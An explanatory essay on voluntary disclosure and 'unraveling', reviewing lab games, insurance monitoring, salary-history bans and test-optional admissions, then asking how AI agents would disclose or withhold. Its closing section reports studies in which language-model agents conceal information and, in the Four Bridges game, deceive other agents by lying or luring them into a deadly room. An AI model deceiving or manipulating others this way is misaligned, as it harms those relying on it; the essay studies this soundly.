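Someone who keeps a fact private can still lose that privacy if the other side infers the fact from their silence. Economists have paid volunteers to play disclosure games to test whether people make such inferences. Participants usually disclose less than the theory predicts, either because receivers think too well of people who stay silent or because senders don't foresee how badly receivers will judge silence. AI agents could take over either role, so it helps to know which explanation is right.

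### Receivers who think too well of silence

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, studied a simple game in which a sender with private information could disclose it for free or say nothing, and a receiver then had to act. The researchers also asked both players what they believed.

Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. How much they withheld depended closely on what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average. Staying silent therefore made sense for senders with bad news, because many receivers were not skeptical enough of silence. Receivers' actions matched their stated beliefs, so they seem to have misjudged silent senders rather than chosen to be kind to them.

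These are the naive receivers of the earlier models, and they protect people who have something to hide. The protection weakens with experience, because receivers lacked skepticism when they did not get repeated feedback. A car insurer gets such feedback when it sees the claims of drivers who stayed silent, but a landlord who turns down a silent applicant never learns what kind of tenant they would have been.

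Competition between senders doesn't necessarily make receivers more careful. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2025), in *Information unraveling and limited depth of reasoning*, review an experiment by Penczynski and Zhang in which buyers faced one seller or several competing ones. Buyers were not skeptical enough in either case, and the problem was worse when sellers competed.

Receivers may also avoid conclusions they dislike. *Motivated Skepticism* (Hagenbach and Saucet, 2025) compared neutral facts with facts that bore on the receiver's self-image. Receivers were less skeptical than they were about neutral facts when skepticism would have led to an unflattering conclusion about themselves, but no more skeptical when it would have led to a flattering one. Hagenbach and Saucet suggest that people may reason in steps and stop early when they don't like where the steps lead. An underwriter's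 self-image doesn't depend on a stranger's driving record, so this bias is unlikely to protect many insurance customers.

### Senders who do not foresee the inference

Benndorf, Kübler and Normann had earlier studied only the senders, in an experiment they ran in Berlin in 2011 and published in 2015. As Benndorf describes in *Privacy and Economics*, the 204 participants played in groups of six "workers", each with a different productivity. A worker could pay 100 points for a certificate that proved their productivity. A formula replaced the employer. Certified workers received exactly their productivity, and the others received the average productivity of everyone without a certificate. Because no employer could misjudge silence, any shortfall in disclosure had to come from the workers, who were the senders.

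Each group played 15 rounds, rotating through three markets with different sets of productivities. In some sessions, the instructions described productivity as the worker's health and the proof as a health certificate. In others, participants saw only a number and a choice between yes and no.

| Workers who should disclose | Predicted disclosure | Health wording | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|
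| 1 of 6 | 17% | 19% | 18% |
| 3 of 6 | 50% | 36% | 45% |
| 5 of 6 | 83% | 53% | 62% |

The theory predicted behavior well when only the best worker had reason to disclose, and least well when it predicted the most unraveling. With the health wording, workers who should have disclosed stayed silent 34% of the time, while those who should have stayed silent disclosed only 6% of the time. With the neutral wording, these figures were 21% and 4%.

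The wording had an effect even though nobody's real health was involved. The effect was statistically clear in the market where three workers should disclose, but not in the one where five should. The neutral version also removed all mention of jobs and employers, so the experiment can't show that the word "health" alone made people more reluctant to disclose.

The third market shows where unraveling stopped. The table gives what each worker would earn by staying silent if everyone more productive had already disclosed, and the share of workers who disclosed.

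| Productivity | Pay for silence | Pay for disclosing, after the fee | Health wording | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 607 | 483 | 507 | 85% | 96% |
| 582 | 458 | 482 | 81% | 91% |
| 551 | 427 | 451 | 65% | 78% |
| 510 | 386 | 410 | 44% | 71% |
| 448 | 324 | 348 | 32% | 35% |
| 200 | 200 | 100 | 10% | 0% |

The gain from disclosing is about 24 points for each of the top five, so a shrinking reward can't explain why disclosure fell from 96% to 35%. However, workers lower in the ranking have to think through more steps. The worker at 607 gains even if everybody else stays silent. The worker at 582 gains only if the worker at 607 discloses, and the worker at 448 has to foresee four other decisions.

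Benndorf explains the pattern with the level-k model, which sorts people by how many steps ahead they reason. A level-0 player doesn't think strategically. A level-1 player assumes everyone else is at level 0, a level-2 player assumes everyone else is at level 1, and so on. In this market, the worker at 607 needs to reason at level 1 to disclose, and the worker at 448 needs to reason at level 5. Workers who should stay silent need only level 1, which would explain why they made so few mistakes.

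Shallow reasoning by some people can make silence the right choice for others. Suppose the worker at 448 in the neutral version expects each of the others to disclose independently at the rates in the table. Silence then pays about 365 on average, compared with 348 for disclosing, because better workers sometimes stay in the pool. Many of the 65% who stayed silent in that position may therefore have understood the game but doubted that the others did.

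Choices matched the theory more often as participants gained practice, reaching more than 90% in the neutral version by the end. Showing participants what all six workers had chosen in the previous round made almost no difference. With that information, 81% of choices matched the theory, compared with 79% when participants learned only their own profit and the market wage.

### When people can watch the chain

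In most real markets, people have time to see what others do, which the theory does not allow for. In their 2025 paper, Benndorf and colleagues tested whether this difference explains incomplete unraveling. They reused the six productivities in the table and gave each group one five-minute period in which anyone could switch between disclosure and silence as often as they liked. Only each person's final choice counted, and a late switch extended the period.

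In some groups, participants could not see the others' choices. In the rest, each participant's screen showed who was currently disclosing and what the participant would earn by disclosing or not. The researchers also compared the fee of 100 with a fee of 28. The table shows how many of the five workers who should have disclosed did so.

| | Fee of 100 | Fee of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices hidden | 55% | 78% |
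| Choices visible | 67% | 95% |

Simultaneous choice is therefore part of the explanation. With the low fee, visible choices brought unraveling close to completion, and all five workers disclosed in 73% of groups. With the high fee, the rise from 55% to 67% could be due to chance, since each condition had only 11 or 12 groups.

Visibility has less effect at the high fee because one worker who refuses to disclose can stop the others from disclosing. If the worker at 607 stays silent, the worker at 582 earns 482 by disclosing and 483 by staying silent, so everyone below 607 has reason to stay silent too. At a fee of 28, the top three all gain from disclosing even if nobody else does.

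Workers also tended to disclose in the order the textbook theory predicts. When no one was disclosing in a high-fee group with visible choices, the worker at 607 was the next to switch 56% of the time. Once that worker alone had disclosed, the worker at 582 was next 53% of the time. At every step, the one worker who stood to gain by switching was the most likely to switch next.

Benndorf and colleagues then checked the level-k explanation against an earlier experiment that had measured how far ahead people reason in this game. There, 82% of people reasoned at least one step ahead, 45% at least three, and only 7% five. Assuming that people who don't reason ahead stay silent, the level-k model predicts from these figures that all five workers will disclose in 0.4% of groups with hidden choices and the high fee, and in 27% with hidden choices and the low fee. The observed shares were zero and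 30%. Few theories of disclosure have made numerical predictions this close, though the researchers don't claim that level-k is the only model that could explain the results.

### Employers who underpay disclosure

Disclosure can also be incomplete for a reason that has little to do with how people read silence. In *Voluntary Disclosure of Private Information and Unraveling in the Market for Lemons* (2018), Benndorf used people as employers instead of a formula. Two employers bid for each worker, who accepted one of the bids.

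These employers judged silence well. They earned only about 7 points on average from hiring a silent worker, so they paid roughly what such workers were worth. They played 18 rounds and saw their results after each, while many of Jin and colleagues' receivers lacked this kind of feedback.

But the employers underpaid workers who disclosed, keeping about 68 points, or 13% of the worker's productivity. Under perfect competition they would have kept nothing. This was in effect an extra fee for disclosing, on top of the price of the certificate. When the certificate cost 100 points, 34% of workers disclosed, compared with a predicted 50%, and when it cost one point, 65% did, compared with a predicted 83%. The underpayment could explain much of the gap at the one-point price. The exact figures are uncertain because each price was tested in only three sessions, but the employers' margin on disclosed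 workers did not shrink in later rounds.

### Refusing a direct question

In other experiments, people punished silence more harshly than the theory requires. *Hiding personal information reveals the worst* (John, Barasz and Norton, 2016) reports seven experiments on people who withhold personal information. Observers judged these people negatively, mainly because hiding made them seem less trustworthy. The people who hid information did not expect this. They often chose to withhold unsavory facts, although observers thought better of those who admitted even questionable behavior.

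In one online survey, participants chose between a job candidate who admitted to having received an F in school and one who declined to answer. PBS reported that 89% picked the candidate who admitted to the F. Nothing is worse than an F, so assuming the worst about the silent candidate could at most make the two equal. Participants thought both had probably failed, but they also marked the silent candidate down for evasiveness.

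This seems to contradict Jin and colleagues, whose receivers were too lenient. The difference is probably that the survey candidate openly refused to answer a question, which attracts more suspicion than not mentioning something. John, Barasz and Norton also found that the harsh judgments arose when people had chosen to hide information, which fits the idea that deniability protects people who stay silent. If so, leaving "previous evictions" blank on a form is far riskier than the earlier games suggest.

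### What students playing for small sums cannot show

Most participants in the Berlin and Düsseldorf experiments were probably students, and they earned about 10 to 16 euros on average for sessions of 45 to 90 minutes. In the 2018 experiment, 400 points were worth one euro, so a gain of 24 points was worth six cents. Someone who would not work through five steps of reasoning for six cents might do so, or pay a broker to do it, if a year's insurance premium were at stake. Professional underwriters also have training and claims data that a student playing an employer lacks.

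Benndorf gives two further reasons to expect more unraveling outside the laboratory. The Berlin groups stayed together for all 15 rounds, so members could have cooperated by staying silent and saving the fees. The computer also assigned productivities at random, whereas people who had worked for a good record might feel more entitled to the higher pay for showing it.

Other features of the experiments have the opposite effect. Participants knew the exact list of productivities in their group, whereas a real landlord has no such list for applicants. They also knew that every silent worker could have bought a certificate, so silent workers could not plausibly claim that they had been unable to get one. And because the productivities were randomly assigned numbers, they revealed nothing personal, so the games mostly leave out people's dislike of being known.

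An experiment with real personal data gives some idea of how much that dislike varies. Benndorf and Normann offered participants money for their contact details, which a large telecommunications company would use for marketing. About five in six sold, at prices as low as 5 euros. The rest refused even when offered 50 euros. If one in six people refused to show their records on principle, and the refusers' records were typical, then under the earlier deniability model the bottom 29% of everyone else could stay silent too. But people who won't sell their contact details to a marketer might still show their records to a landlord, who can turn them away.

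### Replacing one side or both with software

If software replaces only the receiver, the result should resemble the Berlin experiment, where a formula priced silence correctly and people still disclosed too little. Some people would be protected because others had also failed to reason far enough and stayed silent too. But a person used to lenient human readers could lose money without understanding why, since people who hide facts already tend to underestimate how bad hiding them looks.

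Replacing only the sender with an AI agent could slow unraveling. Senders in Jin and colleagues' game withheld bad news because they correctly expected receivers to be lenient. A capable agent dealing with inexperienced people would have the same reason to stay silent, and might be better than its user at recognizing when receivers won't penalize silence. This would protect users but harm the people who deal with them.

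With software on both sides, the closest human comparison is the condition with a low fee and visible choices, where 95% disclosed. Agents could reproduce both features. They reduce the effort of producing a document, and an agent can ask an insurer for quotes with and without a driving record to see how withholding it changes the price, without reasoning about other drivers. Only tests on current language models can show whether they infer that silence signals bad news when they have to work it out for themselves.

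If some people used agents, people without them would also be affected. In the neutral Berlin game, the worker at 448 could expect about 365 points from staying silent because some of the four better workers failed to disclose. If those four had agents that always disclosed when doing so earned them more, the worker at 448 would get 324 points from staying silent and 348 from disclosing, and so would do better to buy the certificate.

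## What happened in markets where disclosure was voluntary

Outside the laboratory, people face the same choice with more money at stake and real facts about themselves to disclose or withhold. Insurers have offered to monitor their driving, employers have stopped asking what they earn, and colleges have made test scores optional. Evidence from these markets is harder to interpret than evidence from a laboratory game because nobody knows each person's true type, but it shows how professionals treat silence in their ordinary work.

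### Monitors in cars

Peppet opened the 2011 article with Tom Goodwin, whose insurer, Progressive, recorded his speed and driving habits with a device in his car. He could get up to 25% off his premium if he kept his mileage low, seldom drove after midnight and avoided slamming on the brakes. The program had about 10,000 customers. Peppet asked how long it would be before refusing a monitor "amounts to an admission of bad driving habits".

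In *Buying Data from Consumers*, Jin and Vasserman (2021) studied a similar program at a major US insurer, using records on more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016. The insurer invited new customers to plug a device into their cars for up to six months. The device tracked mileage, night driving, high speed and harsh braking. Customers got an average of 4.6% off for signing up, and those who finished got a further discount averaging 7% on later renewals. The insurer did not share the data with its competitors.

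Only about 10% to 20% of new customers completed the monitoring. As the theory predicts, they were safer than the rest, making 22% fewer claims than unmonitored drivers in the six months after the device was removed. But the fifth of monitored drivers with the worst scores went on to make 40% more claims than the average unmonitored driver. If the market had fully unraveled, nobody who disclosed would have been a worse risk than those who didn't.

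Drivers were also safer while they were monitored, making about 30% fewer claims with the device in the car than afterwards. The program therefore produced a real gain, unlike the certificates of the five job applicants. Jin and Vasserman estimate the gain at $13.30 per driver per year across the market, 64% of it from safer driving. Customers gained $11.60 and the insurer $7.90, while its competitors lost $6.20.

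The penalty that Peppet feared did not appear. Drivers who declined monitoring paid the same base price as before, mainly because some state regulators objected to any price increase. Jin and Vasserman therefore modeled what the insurer would have done if free to set its own prices. In their model, it would have added a surcharge of only 2.7% for unmonitored drivers and offered a 22.1% discount for signing up.

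Simple arithmetic helps explain why the surcharge would be so small. Suppose 15% of drivers accept monitoring and make 22% fewer claims than the others. The unmonitored drivers then make only about 3% more claims than average, so the insurer has little reason to charge them more. If 80% accepted and the gap stayed the same, the unmonitored drivers would make 21% more claims than average. When few people disclose, those who don't therefore face only a small penalty and have little reason to start.

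Competition also protected drivers who declined monitoring. Drivers must buy liability insurance, so an insurer with no rivals could have raised the surcharge until everyone accepted a monitor. This insurer's customers could instead switch to a company that had no monitoring program and charged them the ordinary price. Until the second half of 2016, no other insurer offered monitoring in the three states Jin and Vasserman used for their model. This protection weakens as monitoring spreads, and by 2017 insurers serving over 60% of the US market offered monitoring.

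The other major obstacle was that drivers disliked the idea of being monitored. The average driver would have needed to expect a gain of $93 to accept it, about 12% of a year's liability premium. For a driver paying the average liability premium of $380 every six months, typical discounts came to only about $44 over the first year. The $93 reflects everything that put people off, including loss of privacy, the effort of driving carefully, hassle and possible misunderstandings about the program. The data don't show how much each one mattered. Safer drivers minded monitoring less, which made the group that signed up safer still.

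Of the drivers who started monitoring, 27% did not finish, and nearly all of these dropped out during a two-month grace period in which the insurer told them what discount to expect. This let drivers learn roughly how they would score before committing to reveal it. The dropouts' claims were only 4% below those of people who had never signed up.

Insurers have since made monitoring easier to accept. According to Consumers' Checkbook's *Should You Let Your Insurer Invade Your Privacy*, many now push customers to sign up, and they collect the data through a phone app or directly from the car. Premiums may fall by as much as 30% or 40%, or not at all. Grieve reports in *To Save Money on Insurance, Drivers Are Agreeing to 'Incredibly Intrusive' Monitoring* that rising premiums are leading more drivers to consider these programs.

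Recent cases against General Motors concern data that drivers may never have chosen to share. Texas sued the company in August 2024, and in January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission accused it of collecting and selling location and driving data without proper consent. The commission said the data went to consumer reporting agencies and that insurers then used it to set premiums and refuse cover. A driver who turned down an insurer's monitor could still have had a driving record on file, in which case the insurer would have little need to infer anything from the refusal.

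### Workers who volunteer their pay

Many US states and cities forbid employers from asking applicants what they earn, but generally let applicants volunteer it. This makes pay a good test of unraveling, because any disclosure has to start with the workers. *Do Workers Comply with Salary History Bans?* (Agan, Cowgill and Gee, 2020) reports a November 2019 survey of Americans in the labor force. In it, 25% said they would disclose their salary whether or not an employer asked, 17% said they would never disclose it, and 58% said they would disclose it only if asked.

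Agan, Cowgill and Gee (2024), in *The Gender Disclosure Gap*, repeated the survey in May 2021. Over the 18 months between surveys, the share who would volunteer their pay rose by 6 to 8 percentage points, and the share who would wait to be asked fell by 11 points. The share who would never disclose seems to have risen slightly too, though this change is less certain. The researchers do not claim that the bans caused these changes. Among the 1,006 respondents across both surveys, 28% would volunteer their pay, 52% would disclose it only if asked, and 19% would never disclose it.

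Respondents also said how a worker's choice would depend on what other applicants did. The last column below combines their answers, taking the share of workers with a favorable salary to be 53%, the share of respondents who thought they were paid more than their peers.

| Share of other applicants who disclose | Would disclose a favorable salary | Would disclose an unfavorable salary | Both groups combined |
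|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 10% | 20% |
| 10% | 46% | 15% | 31% |
| 25% | 51% | 17% | 35% |
| 50% | 65% | 26% | 47% |
| 75% | 75% | 39% | 58% |
| 90% | 86% | 64% | 76% |

Based on these answers, about 20% of workers would disclose even if nobody else did. That is enough to bring in those who need to see 10% disclose, which raises the total to 31%. Those who need to see 25% then join, bringing the total to 35%. The next group would disclose only if half of all applicants did, so disclosure stops spreading.

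These figures show no tipping point. If 90% of applicants disclosed, only 76% would want to continue, and the total would then fall back to 35%. People with bad news still face strong pressure when nearly everyone else discloses, since 64% of those with an unfavorable salary would rather reveal it than be among the 10% who stay silent. But disclosure never reaches that level by itself. The answers are about hypothetical applications, and people might behave differently when they badly need a job.

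About half of the workers surveyed agreed to some extent that they were fundamentally uncomfortable answering an employer's question about their pay. Men were more likely than women to volunteer their pay (34% to 22%), and the gap remained after Agan and colleagues controlled for pay, industry, occupation and education. Respondents seem to have cared less about the information leaking to third parties than about its effect on the job offer. Three quarters agreed that they would decide whether to disclose based entirely on what would get them the best offer.

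### How recruiters treated silence

Agan, Cowgill and Gee (2023), in *Salary History and Employer Demand*, studied what employers infer when an applicant does not state a salary. They posed as a company hiring a software engineer and paid 256 recruiters to assess eight applications each, without telling them that the job and the applicants were invented. Some application forms asked for the applicant's current salary and others did not. The researchers also chose at random which applicants gave a figure.

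On average, recruiters suggested offers about $7,300 higher for applicants who disclosed their pay. Applicants whose pay was at the 75th percentile for their current firm got offers $11,800 higher than silent applicants, while those at the 25th percentile got almost the same offers as silent applicants. So the recruiters treated silent applicants as if their pay was around the 25th percentile.

The recruiters judged silent applicants much less harshly than the theory, which assumes that a silent person is the worst type, but they may still have been too harsh. In the surveys, 27% of workers who thought they were paid more than their colleagues would volunteer their salary, compared with 29% of those who thought they were paid less. If software engineers behave the same way, recruiters can learn almost nothing from silence about where someone ranks within a firm, and they should have placed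 silent applicants near the middle.

The recruiters had some reason for their estimate, because 59% of the applications they saw disclosed a salary. If these had been the best-paid 59%, the applicants who stayed silent would have averaged around the 20th percentile. The estimate therefore makes sense only if the recruiters believed that disclosure tracked higher pay almost perfectly. The survey's question about colleagues' pay was also crude, and many people don't know what their colleagues earn. Even so, the recruiters were less lenient than the receivers in the laboratory game.

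The recruiters also treated an applicant who ignored a question about pay much the same as one who never brought it up, and any difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Yet the surveys suggest that the two kinds of silence should mean very different things. When employers don't ask, 72% of workers stay silent, most of them because they are waiting for the question, but only about 20% stay silent when asked. A ban on asking therefore makes silence much more common, but may not make recruiters more forgiving of it.

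Recruiters penalized women less than men for silence. They offered silent men about $10,800 less than men who disclosed, while the gap for women was about $3,900. Agan and colleagues suggest that recruiters infer less from women's silence because they expect women to be less comfortable with disclosure. If a group is known to be reluctant for reasons unrelated to pay, its members' silence is less likely to be read as bad news, but they also gain less from disclosing good news.

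Disclosing a high salary also had a drawback, because recruiters took it as a stronger sign of other good offers than of ability. For each extra dollar of disclosed pay, they raised their estimate of a typical competing offer by 77 cents but raised the most they would pay the applicant by only 65 cents. Above $70,000, each extra $10,000 of disclosed salary made recruiters 4 percentage points less likely to recommend a callback.

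A salary is thus both a record and a clue to the lowest offer an applicant would accept, as in the earlier payslip example. Disclosing a high salary raises any offer that follows, but may put off an employer who can't afford to compete. Some well-paid applicants could therefore do better by staying silent, so recruiters can less safely assume that anyone who doesn't mention pay is badly paid. This limit on unraveling would remain even if every applicant had a payslip ready to send and every recruiter reasoned perfectly.

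### Test scores that applicants kept to themselves

More than 700 American colleges had made the SAT optional by the time Peppet wrote. In the early study Peppet cites, applicants with the highest scores still sent them, as the theory predicts, but some with mid-range scores did not, perhaps because of the norm against disclosure discussed earlier.

More recent evidence suggests that applicants may also withhold scores because they misjudge which ones are good. Dartmouth College made scores optional during the pandemic and brought the requirement back in February 2024, after its faculty researchers found that some applicants from less advantaged backgrounds were withholding scores that would have helped them get in.

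For example, suppose that a college's typical admitted student scored 1500 out of 1600, and an applicant scored 1400 at a high school where the average is 1000. The applicant reasonably compares 1400 with 1500 and withholds the score, not knowing that the admissions office would have compared it with 1000 and been impressed.

In the standard theory, senders know how receivers will rank them. But an applicant who doesn't know whether an SAT score of 1400 will help may withhold it for fear that it will hurt, just as applicants with low scores do, and the college can't tell them apart. At Dartmouth, withholding scores hurt some of the applicants whom the right to withhold them was supposed to help.

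### A nutrition label and a photograph

Two studies of product markets isolate obstacles that are harder to separate when people disclose facts about themselves. The first, *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000), compared salad dressing labels and supermarket sales before and after a 1990 law made nutrition labels compulsory on most packaged food in the United States. When labels were voluntary, every low-fat dressing had one, but most of the higher-fat dressings did not.

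The unraveling had therefore started with the lowest-fat dressings and stopped before reaching the rest. Labels were cheap to print and shoppers could trust them, so neither cost nor doubts about proof can easily explain why it stopped. But shoppers couldn't tell the unlabeled dressings apart. Some had far more fat than others, and when the law required labels on all of them, the fattest lost a significant share of their sales. Shoppers had evidently underestimated how much fat those brands contained.

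Even so, the result doesn't quite fit the theory. The leanest of the unlabeled dressings should have gained by printing a label, which would have separated it from the fattest. Perhaps its maker thought listing the fat content would only remind shoppers of something they were happy to ignore. Whatever the reason, shoppers who rarely think about a missing label put little pressure on companies to provide one.

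The other study, by the economist Gregory Lewis, looked at used cars on the auction site eBay Motors. As Peppet describes it, sellers posted photographs of a car's exterior because this cost them little and buyers could check the photographs against the car when they collected it. Buyers took missing photographs as a sign that the seller had something to hide. Sellers disclosed less when information cost more to provide.

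Lewis's result supports the idea that technology can start unraveling without a new law or a change in attitudes to privacy. A cheap camera and a fast connection were enough to make buyers suspicious of a car listed without photos. But a dented door doesn't embarrass anyone as a medical record might, and a seller loses little privacy by showing it. The used-car market therefore shows what happens when proof becomes easier to provide and people have few other reasons to withhold it.

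### What an agent would change

Unraveling went furthest where disclosing took little money or effort, the receiver could check the information, and everybody agreed on what counted as good. It stalled where one of these conditions was missing, or where people minded others knowing about them.

| Market | Who disclosed | What happened to the silent | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used cars | Sellers who could photograph the exterior cheaply | Buyers suspected hidden damage | Cost of proving other facts |
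| Salad dressing | All low-fat brands, a minority of others | The fattest brands kept customers they later lost | Shoppers couldn't judge unlabeled brands |
| Test scores | Top scorers, but not all in the middle | Some missed a chance of admission | Norms, and not knowing which scores help |
| Salaries | 28% unasked, about 80% if asked | Recruiters assumed pay near the 25th percentile | Waiting to be asked, discomfort, fear of seeming expensive |
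| Driving | 10% to 20% of new customers | No surcharge | Dislike of monitoring, and rivals that didn't monitor |

The obstacle to salary disclosure that an agent could most easily remove is workers' habit of waiting to be asked. More than half of workers would disclose their pay if asked but wouldn't volunteer it. If their agents acted as though every employer had asked, disclosure would rise from 28% to about 80% without anyone becoming more willing to disclose. An agent might do this simply because its user once gave it permission to share the figure. Only people who refuse outright would then stay silent, and recruiters, who already judge silence harshly, would have better reason to do so.

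Agents could also tell people whether their news is good. An agent with access to salary surveys could work out that its user earns more than most people in the same job, and one with data on past admissions could tell the student with 1400 to send the score. Sending it would clearly benefit that student and probably the college. Such advice would also make silence more revealing, because fewer people would withhold good news by mistake.

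A phone can already record speed and braking, so an agent could score its user's driving privately for a few months and approach an insurer only if the result was good. The drivers who dropped out during the grace period did something similar, but the insurer knew they had started, whereas it would not know about a private trial. Once insurers realized that most drivers could test themselves, however, they would have more reason to suspect those who sent nothing.

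The $93 that kept the average driver away from monitoring includes both hassle and dislike of being watched, and agents could remove only the hassle. Jin and Vasserman can't tell which part is larger, though this matters more for predicting the effect of agents than almost anything else in their study.

Agents would also make it easier to change insurers. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average driver passes up $284 a year by not moving to a cheaper company. An agent that checked every insurer at each renewal could recover much of this, and could move a driver who dislikes monitoring to a company that doesn't ask for it. That would make it harder for any single insurer to charge drivers more for withholding data. But if safe drivers' agents moved them to insurers that rewarded monitoring, the remaining companies would be left with riskier drivers and have to raise their prices. Drivers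 who wanted privacy would then pay more even at an insurer that never asked for data.

The speed of this process would depend on who holds the data. The insurer in the study could afford generous discounts because its rivals couldn't see the scores. Jin and Vasserman estimate that if it had to share them, it would cut its ideal sign-up discount from 22.1% to 8.3%, and the monitored share of the whole market would be 3.4% instead of 4.4%. An agent that kept its user's driving record and showed it to every insurer would likewise give each insurer less reason to pay to collect one. But insurers would also have less need to pay, since the record would already exist and sending it to another insurer would cost almost nothing.

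## Do AI agents reason about silence as the theory assumes?

An agent that can send records easily speeds up unraveling only if the agents on both sides reason well about silence. The receiver's agent has to treat a missing record as bad news. The sender's agent has to foresee this, show the records that help its user and hold back the rest. No published experiment appears to have tested language models on all of this in the standard game, where one side can prove a fact and the other then sets a price. Several recent experiments test parts of it, mostly with facts that nobody can prove.

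### The closest test so far

In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) had language models play a game called MixTalk. The sender privately knows 12 or 24 facts, each scored from 0 to 4. The game presents these facts as part of a job application, an insurance claim or a used-car listing. The sender chooses which facts to state, and each one it states slightly lowers its payoff. Half of the facts are checkable, but the receiver can make only a few checks. It then estimates every fact, including those the sender left out. The sender wants high estimates for some facts and accurate estimates for others.

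Each receiver's "pessimism" score measures how far its estimates of omitted facts fell below the average it could expect beforehand. A receiver that reads silence as bad news should score above zero. The table shows these scores for the 12-fact game and the share of facts, weighted by importance, that each model left out as the sender.

| Model | Left out, 12 facts | Left out, 24 facts | Pessimism, 12 facts |
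|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 8% | 50% | 0.10 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 9% | 54% | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 mini | 17% | 54% | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 77% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 60% | 0.03 |

With 12 facts, all five models penalized omissions slightly. With 24 facts, when senders left out at least half, the scores for Kimi, Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini were between −0.02 and 0. On average, these three receivers guessed the missing facts as though the omissions carried no information.

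In one variation closer to the unraveling game, Grok was the sender, GPT-5 mini was the receiver, and the receiver learned the true value of anything Grok disclosed. Grok largely stopped inventing facts and revealed only favorable ones, as the theory predicts. But GPT-5 mini was less pessimistic than in the versions where claims were harder to check, although in theory silence should look worse when proof is available.

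The game's design was partly responsible for the receivers' low pessimism about silence. Their instructions told them to fall back on the average when they had no information, which discourages them from inferring that silence hides bad news. Senders also had to give something up to state a fact, so they could have a reason to omit it even if it wasn't bad. No people played, so the agents' scores can't be compared with human ones. The results show that these agents don't reliably punish silence unprompted, but not whether they could.

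A second study tested how models respond to evidence they see, rather than to evidence someone withholds. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) split criminal trials from London's Old Bailey into pieces of evidence and showed them over three rounds to a model acting as the court. The larger models' beliefs correlated moderately with those that probability theory prescribes. Because a script fixed the order of the evidence and eventually revealed all of it, a missing item never reflected anyone's choice, and the court had nothing to infer from its absence.

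### The missing experiment

A direct test could reuse the Berlin game with six workers, for which human results already exist. AI agents would play the workers, the employers or both, with people in any remaining roles. Researchers would vary the fee for a certificate and the share of workers who have none to show.

The amount the employer's agent pays silent senders would then show how well it reasons about silence. In the earlier deniability model, with types from 0 to 1, a rational receiver would pay silent senders 0.33 if a quarter of senders had no evidence, while one that inferred nothing from silence would pay 0.5.

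Before each worker's agent decides whether to disclose, the researchers should also ask it how much it expects the worker to earn if it stays silent. This would distinguish an agent that fails to foresee the penalty for silence from one that foresees it and stays silent anyway. Economics textbooks explain unraveling, so a model that recognizes the game might recite the textbook answer. Some versions of the experiment should therefore look like ordinary rental applications or insurance quotes.

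The auctions that Erdogan and colleagues simulated don't fill this gap, because the agents in them never decided what to show.

### Senders that say too much

When agents choose their own words, they tend to reveal more than the theory predicts. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) collected 39,569 messages from eight models playing a classic game of unverifiable advice. The sender sees a number between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to guess it exactly, while the sender wants the guess to be too high by an amount *b*. Because the receiver knows about this bias, an exact figure isn't credible, and in equilibrium the sender can convey only a range. When *b* is 0.12, for instance, the sender can convey only whether the number is above or below 0.26.

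The models instead stated the true number plus *b*. When *b* was 0.01, 99.5% of their reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Anyone who knows *b* can subtract it and recover the secret, so the exaggeration achieved nothing. By a standard measure of information, the messages revealed 1.8 to 4.5 times as much as the theory's most informative outcome. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff made almost no difference. People in laboratory versions of the game also reveal more than the theory predicts.

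Four newer reasoning models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K3) stated a correct range in 20% to 99% of messages when told how many ranges the theory allows. With the same hint, GPT-4o and three other older models without extended reasoning almost never did. Without the hint, even the reasoning models didn't use the ranges.

The models had no reason to give only the range, as Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge. The receiver was a statistical program fitted to each sender's habits, so it corrected for the exaggeration. When *b* is 0.12, the sender's average loss is about 0.014 if it reveals the number and 0.050 if it gives only the range. The experiment therefore can't show what these models would do when vagueness or silence would benefit the sender.

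The Chameleon, a party game, does reward concealment. All players except one, the chameleon, know a secret word from a public list. Each player says a one-word clue, and the group then votes on who the chameleon is. The chameleon wins by escaping the vote or by guessing the word after being caught. A good clue therefore has to convince the other players that the speaker knows the word without helping the chameleon guess it.

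Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025), in *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, ran 100 four-player games for each pairing of models, with 16 possible words. When GPT-5 played every role, the group caught the chameleon 64 times, but the chameleon guessed the word every time, so the group never won. A group that gave meaningless clues and always accused the first player would win 23% of games, because the accusation would be right a quarter of the time and the chameleon would then guess wrong 15 times in 16. None of the six models tested won more than 11% of games. With GPT-4.1 in every role, the first clue alone let the chameleon guess the word about 85% of the time.

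Telling the models to be cryptic reduced the caught chameleon's success only modestly, from 86% to 68% with Llama 3.1 70B and from 71% to 68% with Qwen3 32B. Directly adjusting the models' internal activations lowered these figures to 48% and 56%. Karabag and colleagues suggest that the models can conceal information but underestimate how much others can infer.

If agents make the mistake about silence that John, Barasz and Norton found in people, they will withhold mediocre records in the belief that nobody will think worse of their users. Silence would then cost users money that their agents didn't expect them to lose. Agents that talk too freely could instead send a poor record that would have been safer to withhold, much as agents leak facts while shopping.

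### When others know that somebody knows

*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on deniability. Four agents in a Minecraft world each choose one of four rooms. Three rooms contain food, which is worth most to an agent that has the room to itself, and the fourth is deadly. One agent secretly learns which room is deadly. In the basic version, the others don't know that anyone has this information, so silence arouses no suspicion.

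The informed agent deceived the others in 73% of 392 games. Casey and colleagues count silence as deception, along with lies and attempts to lure others into the deadly room. The rate ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Grok mostly withheld the information, while the two Claude models mostly proposed the deadly room to another agent. Within the same family, more capable models were no more honest.

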